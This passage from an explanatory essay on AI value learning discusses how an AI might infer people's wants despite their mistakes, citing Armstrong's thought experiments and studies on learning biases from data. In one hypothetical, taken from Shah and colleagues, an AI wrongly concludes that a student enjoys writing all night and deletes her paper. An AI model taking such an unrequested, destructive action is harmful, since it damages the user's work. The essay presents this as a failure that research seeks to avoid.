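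But suppose her only mistake was choosing television, when she would have enjoyed the book more. If the one label is "coffee was not a mistake", the AI concludes that she never makes mistakes and turns on the television. If the label is "television was a mistake", the AI concludes that she always makes mistakes, and so is wrong about both coffee and the bus. Either label leaves only one combination, so the AI has no doubt about its answer. A second label would reveal the problem only if one of the two labels was about television.

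Builders can weaken the rule to "she makes at most one mistake", which leaves four combinations, including the true one, but the AI may then need all three labels. They can also keep the strong rule and allow for some doubt, for example by giving "always" and "never" 47% probability each and the other six combinations 1% each. After learning that coffee was not a mistake, the AI is 94% sure that she never makes mistakes. If it then learns that television was a mistake, it abandons the rule and is evenly divided about the bus, which is a reasonable conclusion from two labels. The 1% is also a normative assumption.

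### The alien who believes the wrong statements

The example assumes that the AI knows how to interpret a label. Armstrong wrote a story about an alien who doesn't. She notices that what humans say depends on whether they are in public or private, and whether they are upset or calm. Her own species is roughly at its most sincere when speaking publicly under strong emotion, so she assumes that humans are too. She finds plenty of support for this. People praise the powerful in public and mock them in private, but also go out of their way to serve them, so their conduct matches the praise. Some people even write calmly about how authentic strong emotions are, and she concludes that they have accidentally revealed a little of the truth.

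Calmly explaining her error to her achieves nothing, because she gives calm statements no weight. She may even agree politely, as she thinks custom requires, so people take a long time to realise that she hasn't changed her mind. If they then make the same point emotionally in public, other people contradict them, and their performance seems forced. She concludes, correctly, that emotional speech doesn't count when people have planned it calmly, which makes her even harder to correct.

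The alien's problem also affects labels. The label "The bus was a mistake" halved the number of combinations only because the AI took it to be true. If the AI doesn't know whether the labeller is sincere, it has to consider 16 combinations, because each of the original eight could come with a sincere or an insincere label. The label rules out half of the 16, but all eight accounts of what the woman wants and where she went wrong remain, so the AI has learned nothing about the bus. It needs some rule for interpreting labels before any of them can help.

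One of Armstrong's readers was surprised that the alien was so confident, and thought that someone who couldn't learn a theory of mind should be too uncertain to act. Someone replied that the alien's predictions might be excellent, perhaps better than people's predictions about themselves. In that case, nothing she observed would make her doubt her interpretation. An alien who doubted it anyway would do less harm, but she still wouldn't know which statements to believe.

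Another reader didn't see why the problem would arise for AI, since builders have to give an AI labelled examples of good and bad outcomes anyway, and these would presumably teach it whether to trust a calm supervisor or an emotional one. This is largely right about current training methods. Training adjusts a network to match whatever labels it is given, whether or not the labellers are sincere. The procedure therefore contains the rule "treat these labels as true", so the rule an AI needs may be very short. The story applies better to an AI that treats what people say as evidence about what they want, such as an assistant that has to interpret its user's complaints.

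A third reader thought the alien was partly right. People in distress say things they don't mean, but some people use strong emotion to express what they would otherwise hold back. Armstrong agreed the contrast between calm and emotional speech is only a rough approximation. If builders wrote down "trust calm statements", their AI would misunderstand a man who can't admit he hates his job unless he is shouting.

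Some readers suggested ways for the alien to find out for herself. She could pick a fact that people have a reason to lie about, and check whether their public or private statements are more often true. This would show her when people are honest about facts, but she would have to assume that they are honest about their wants in the same circumstances. She could also ignore what people say and watch how they spend their energy. Someone replied that she would then conclude that humans don't want to be rich, because they pass up many profits that are obvious to her. To avoid this, she has to tell whether people didn't notice an opportunity, didn't care about it, or couldn't plan far enough ahead. One reader thought this was a normal part of understanding any creature. When distant ants don't come to spilled sugar, nobody concludes that ants dislike sugar. Armstrong agreed that she needs these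 distinctions, but noted that each one adds an assumption.

### How a definition can limit a method

Armstrong gave another reason to include a written part. He argued that a definition of preferences makes it clearer when a particular method of finding them stops working. He regards asking a person, watching her, scanning her brain and consulting people who know her as methods of finding her preferences, and wants a separate definition of the preferences themselves. His own definition refers to judgements of better and worse in a person's mental models.

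| Method | When it works | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Asking her | She has no reason to hide her judgement | She wants to please or deceive the listener |
| Watching her choices | Her picture of the options is accurate | She misreads a label or overlooks an option |
| Consulting an observer | The observer understands how she sees the situation | The observer lacks important information or dislikes her |

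Suppose an employee tells his manager that he would love to work on Saturday. An AI that defined preferences as whatever people say they want would have to count this as one, unless someone had written an exception for employees talking to managers. An AI with Armstrong's definition could treat the remark as evidence and assess how closely it matches the man's own judgement of working versus not working that day. Armstrong hoped that an AI could then work out when to distrust each method, so that its builders wouldn't have to list the exceptions.

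This helps only if the AI can tell that the man has a reason to please his manager, which already requires some theory of mind. Nobody can read his mental model directly, so the AI can't compare it with what he said. So the definition is more useful for specifying what an AI should look for than for checking whether the AI has found it.

Another of Armstrong's readers proposed using two methods to check each other. An AI could compare what people do with what they approve of, because different biases affect the two. For example, people discount the future more in their actions than in their stated views. The reader argued that a person's wants are the same in both cases, so any difference must come from a bias in at least one. The comparison would reveal a bias in the smoker who accepts cigarettes but disapproves of smoking. It would not show whether the bias affects her behaviour or her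 disapproval, so the alien might still decide that the disapproval was insincere. The reader accepted that an AI would still need labels and information about what counts as a bias, but hoped that it might need far less of both.

### Faults in the human capacity

An AI that copied the human capacity to judge others would also copy its faults, such as attributing motives to the wind, the stars and the stock market. Armstrong observed that the same empathy module produces both these errors and people's mostly correct judgements of one another. Weakening the module would reduce these errors but make its judgements of people less accurate. A written rule could avoid this trade-off by leaving the module as it is and restricting what the AI applies it to.

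People also misjudge groups they don't belong to. Armstrong's example is that they see an out-group as united and often openly evil. The reader steve2152 added that people partly choose when to use empathy. A torturer soon stops empathising with the victim because it is painful, while someone playing with a teddy bear empathises with the bear because it is pleasant. An AI that copied an observer's module might copy these habits too. Its builders could require it to judge members of every group by the same procedure.

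The way people explain behaviour also varies between cultures. In 1984, Joan Miller published a comparison of how people in the United States and Hindus in India explained other people's behaviour. Macmillan's *Cultural difference in making attributions*, a textbook figure based on her data, shows that among explanations that referred to either the person or the situation, a higher proportion referred to personality or attitudes in the United States than in India. The difference was greater among adults than among children. *Culture and Cause* reports that American and Chinese students also differed in how they saw the causes of social events, but not of physical events. In explaining the same crimes, English-language newspapers put more emphasis on character, and Chinese-language newspapers put more on circumstances.

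Such differences affect what an AI would infer about what people want. Suppose a man misses his sister's wedding. An observer who explains this by his character may conclude that he doesn't care much about her, while one who looks for circumstances may conclude only that something stopped him. The greater difference among adults suggests that people learn part of how they explain behaviour from their culture, which counts against Armstrong's expectation that empathy modules vary little from person to person. But these studies compared explanations of behaviour, so they don't show how often observers from different cultures would disagree about what someone wants. Lillard's *Other Folks' Theories of Mind and Behavior* reviews ethnographic and experimental reports to examine whether parts of the European-American theory of mind are universal.

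Builders need a standard for correcting these faults. For the weather, they can use physics, which predicts storms much better than the idea of an angry sky does. For out-groups, they can use evidence that the members disagree with each other, and listen to what the members say about themselves. The cultural difference is harder. If builders told an AI to give more weight to circumstances, Miller's Indian participants might see this as a correction and her American participants as a new error. Armstrong treats an error as a departure from what human theories of mind have in common, but this doesn't help where they differ. There, the builders would have to use their own judgement, which comes from the same capacity they are trying to correct. They can at least take more time than an observer would in the moment, and consult people from both cultures.

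### Learning people's mistakes from data

Researchers have tested some combinations, mostly in simulations. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, wanted an AI to learn people's biases, because a written account may name the wrong ones. Their example is a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and finishes late. If an AI assumed that she overvalued immediate pleasure, it might conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the paper so that she could write it again.

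In their system, a neural network acts as the planner, taking a map and a reward function and producing a policy. The researchers can hold the rewards fixed and adjust the network until it matches a person's behaviour, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they added written assumptions. In both versions of the system, they assumed a person plans the same way in similar situations. In one version, they also assumed they knew what the person wanted in some tasks. They trained the network on 7,000 of these tasks, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. In the other version, they assumed the person was close to optimal. They first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 examples of the person's behaviour.

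The tasks took place on 14 × 14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties and moves sometimes went wrong. There were six kinds of simulated person. One planned perfectly, two were the naive and sophisticated planners that Evans and colleagues described, and the others were short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Each kind was simulated with and without random noise, for 12 in total. The table shows how much of the possible reward an AI would earn by planning perfectly for the wants it had inferred. The last column shows how well it predicted the perfect planner's moves after the grid's walls changed.

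| Source of the planner | Reward earned, average of all 12 | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes perfect planning | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assumes the exponential formula | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Starts near perfect, then adjusts | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learned with no starting assumption | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last two rows differ only in the written assumption that people are close to optimal. Without it, the AI predicted behaviour best, but its idea of what people wanted was almost worthless, as the theorem would lead us to expect. The comparison also shows that a fairly vague written assumption can be enough in a simple world.

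Shah and colleagues found that when a person planned perfectly, an AI that used an exact planning algorithm earned 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the network that had learned from known rewards. They concluded that the network's imprecision outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, and called for a middle ground between learning from data and using known biases. But the exact algorithm assumed that people were nearly free of noise. For people who planned well but acted noisily, it earned only 8.7%, and it averaged 71.9% over all 12 kinds of people. Which approach is better therefore depends on how erratic people are, and the study involved no real people.

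The written assumptions also need more work. In an interview with Filan (2020), Shah called the version with known rewards unrealistic. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, since two tickets give exactly twice the chance of winning as one. This would make some rewards known, but only for people who want the prize. Shah also said he couldn't formally define what it means to plan "in the same way", because a single planner can contain separate instructions for every situation. In practice, he relied on the tendency of neural networks to find simple solutions.

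People may also change how they plan as they gain experience. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier work on learning people's errors assumes that the way people choose actions stays fixed. If the student allows twice as long for her next paper, an AI that still expects her to underestimate the time she needs will misread her plan.

### A written structure with learned details

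Shah and colleagues' system is one way to divide the work, and there are at least two others.

| What builders write | What they learn or copy | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The general form of human choice | The details for each person | The true pattern doesn't fit the form |
| Corrections to a judge | The judge's verdicts | The corrections miss a fault or create a new one |
| Rules for unfamiliar situations | Judgements in familiar ones | The AI misplaces the boundary, or the rules are wrong |

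In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) use the first division to model how people decide which of two patients should get a donated kidney. They specify in advance that a person first simplifies each fact about the patients, then combines the results by a fixed rule. The system learns how each person simplifies the facts. For example, some people care only whether a patient has any dependents, not how many. The models predicted people's decisions at least as well as earlier models, and are easier to inspect than an ordinary neural network.

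Cousins and colleagues derive this structure from several written requirements, including that the order in which someone sees the patients shouldn't affect the choice. They say that their requirements partly describe how people decide and partly prescribe how they should. If a person tends to favour the first patient on the page, the model can't represent that as one of her preferences. Most people would probably agree with this, but it is harder to say what an AI should do about someone who treats a parent of one child and a parent of four alike. She may be saving effort, or she may believe that the number shouldn't matter, and the model can learn her rule without showing which.

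Builders can have a language model write the structure for them. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to write models of human choice as short computer programs, which people can read and object to. One of these programs has five adjustable numbers, including how fast the person learns, how consistently they pick the better option and how strongly they avoid actions that led to bad results.

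Networks trained on large amounts of data can also reveal what a written structure leaves out. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes one network that was trained on about 13,000 problems involving risky choices and captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. Another, trained on 82.8 million moves from a board game, exposed systematic failures in a written model of how players plan. Builders could use such networks to find where their written structure predicts people badly, but they would then have to decide whether to explain each failure by adding a new want or a new mistake to the structure.

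### A judge with written corrections

The second division relies on a judge that already makes humanlike judgements, such as a copy of the empathy module or a language model. Builders have to decide which judge to use, what to ask it and how to correct its answers.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model as the judge and combine it with the exponential formula for human choice. Normally, β has the same value for every answer that people give in preference training. Horter and colleagues have the judge estimate the probability D that a given answer reflects a bias, and then set

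β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to a half, and k controls how sharply it falls. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, an answer with a 10% chance of bias gets a β of 0.98, and an answer with a 90% chance gets 0.02. (These values are only for illustration.) The AI then learns almost nothing from the second answer. The judge looks at the answer as well as the question, so someone who avoids a common mistake still counts fully.

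They tested this on questions designed to reveal about 30 biases. Instead of collecting answers from people, they built a set of preferences in which the biased answer won three times out of four. Before training on these preferences, a language model chose the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. After training, it chose that answer about 2% of the time with a fixed β and 67.6% of the time with the adjusted β. When five out of six preferences were biased, the result with the adjusted β fell to 53.5%. The method gives biased answers less weight but doesn't infer what people would have said without the bias, so it needs enough unbiased answers to learn from.

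The judge also needed correcting, so Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to check whether it tended to get that bias backwards, and reversed its verdicts if it did. This resembles combining a few labels with the rule that a person makes mistakes always or never. Reversing the verdicts helps if the judge is consistently wrong, but not if its accuracy is close to chance. Compared with a fixed β, training with the adjusted β raised the share of unbiased answers by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four with accuracy below 55%.

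These are large improvements, but they came on questions with agreed answers. In a well-known example, people read about a politically active woman called Linda and judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. No such argument settles whether the smoker's desire for a cigarette is a mistake. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that it may be paternalistic for a language model to override what people say, but reply that they do this only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. The standard for correcting people therefore comes from psychologists, and the method is most defensible where few people would dispute that standard.

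### Written rules for unfamiliar situations

Armstrong expects the empathy module to start failing outside typical situations, for example if people can alter their own minds at will, merge with machines or create new kinds of beings. The third division therefore uses human judgement in familiar situations and written rules elsewhere. Builders have to specify where familiar situations end and what the AI should do beyond them.

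An AI could look for the boundary by consulting many observers from different cultures. It could treat a case as familiar when they agree and switch to the written rules when their answers vary widely. But people sometimes agree and are wrong, as when a whole community believes a storm is angry. They also disagree about some very familiar cases, including the smoker.

The rules are difficult to write because nobody has had much chance to test them. Suppose builders write that an AI should ignore any desire it has caused. This would stop it from giving people a drug that makes them want whatever is easiest to provide. But if the AI recommends a treatment for depression and the patient starts wanting to see her friends again, it should not ignore that desire. The builders could make an exception for treatments that restore a person's ordinary desires, but the AI would then have to judge what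 those desires are and whether the treatment restored them. It would be relying on human judgement again, outside the situations where that judgement works best.

An AI could also be more cautious beyond the boundary by asking people more often and avoiding changes they can't reverse. It would still need a rule about whom to ask, and the people it asks may be the ones whose minds have changed.

### Errors from both sides

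Combining the two routes can introduce errors from both. Suppose, for illustration, that each label has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, and that the "always or never" rule holds for 80% of people. With three labels and no rule, the AI gets all three of the woman's wants right 86% of the time. With the rule and one label, it does so only 76% of the time, because both the rule and the label have to be right.

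The mixture is more likely to get everything right when there are many decisions. With 20 decisions, all 20 labels would be right only 36% of the time, while the rule and one label would give a completely correct answer 76% of the time. But if the rule holds and the single label is wrong, the AI gets every one of her wants backwards, whereas with separate labels it would still get most of them right.

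Errors are also harder to trace when the two routes are combined. If one label marks coffee as no mistake and another marks television as a mistake, the rule may be false, or one of the labels may be wrong. The AI can't tell which without knowing how reliable each source is. Builders must decide which part takes precedence when the two conflict. Suppose a written rule forbids the AI to attribute wants to animals, but its copied judge concludes that a dog at the door wants to go out. Most people would agree with the judge about the dog, but disagree with it if it attributed spite to a thunderstorm. Always giving the same part precedence would therefore get one of these cases wrong.

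There is also some evidence that builders with enough labels don't need a written planner. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained networks directly on pairs of behaviour and known rewards. Their method scored close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' grid tasks, and did at least as well as the earlier method with known rewards for every kind of simulated person. It also worked on tasks with a simulated robot arm. In one, the AI had to infer from gestures towards a target that it should pick up an object and place it there. It scored 0.82, where 1 means reaching the goal, compared with 0.90 for an AI given the true rewards.

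Schwarzer and colleagues also tested demonstrations in which the demonstrator systematically reached for the wrong place. The AI could still infer the goal if the error was consistent, because labelled examples had taught it how demonstrations related to goals. The researchers prove that with unlimited data, and under some technical conditions, their method approaches the best result that the observed behaviour allows. But the people the AI encounters later must behave like those in the training data. If behaviour changes, a written assumption about how people plan may be more useful, provided the assumption still holds.

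The method also needs a lot of labels. In their largest experiments, Schwarzer and colleagues used 12.8 million, with 10,000 labelled situations for each of 1,280 tasks. With demonstrations that circled around the wrong place, the AI scored 0.93 on a task that only required reaching a target and 0.78 on one that required picking up an object and placing it. With 80 tasks and 100 labels each, the scores fell to 0.50 and 0.02. The labels were easy to produce because a simulator supplied the true rewards. No simulator can supply them for what people want in everyday life, and Schwarzer and colleagues describe estimating rewards from annotations, stated preferences or facial expressions as an important open problem. Using such signals as labels requires an assumption about how they relate to what a person wants.
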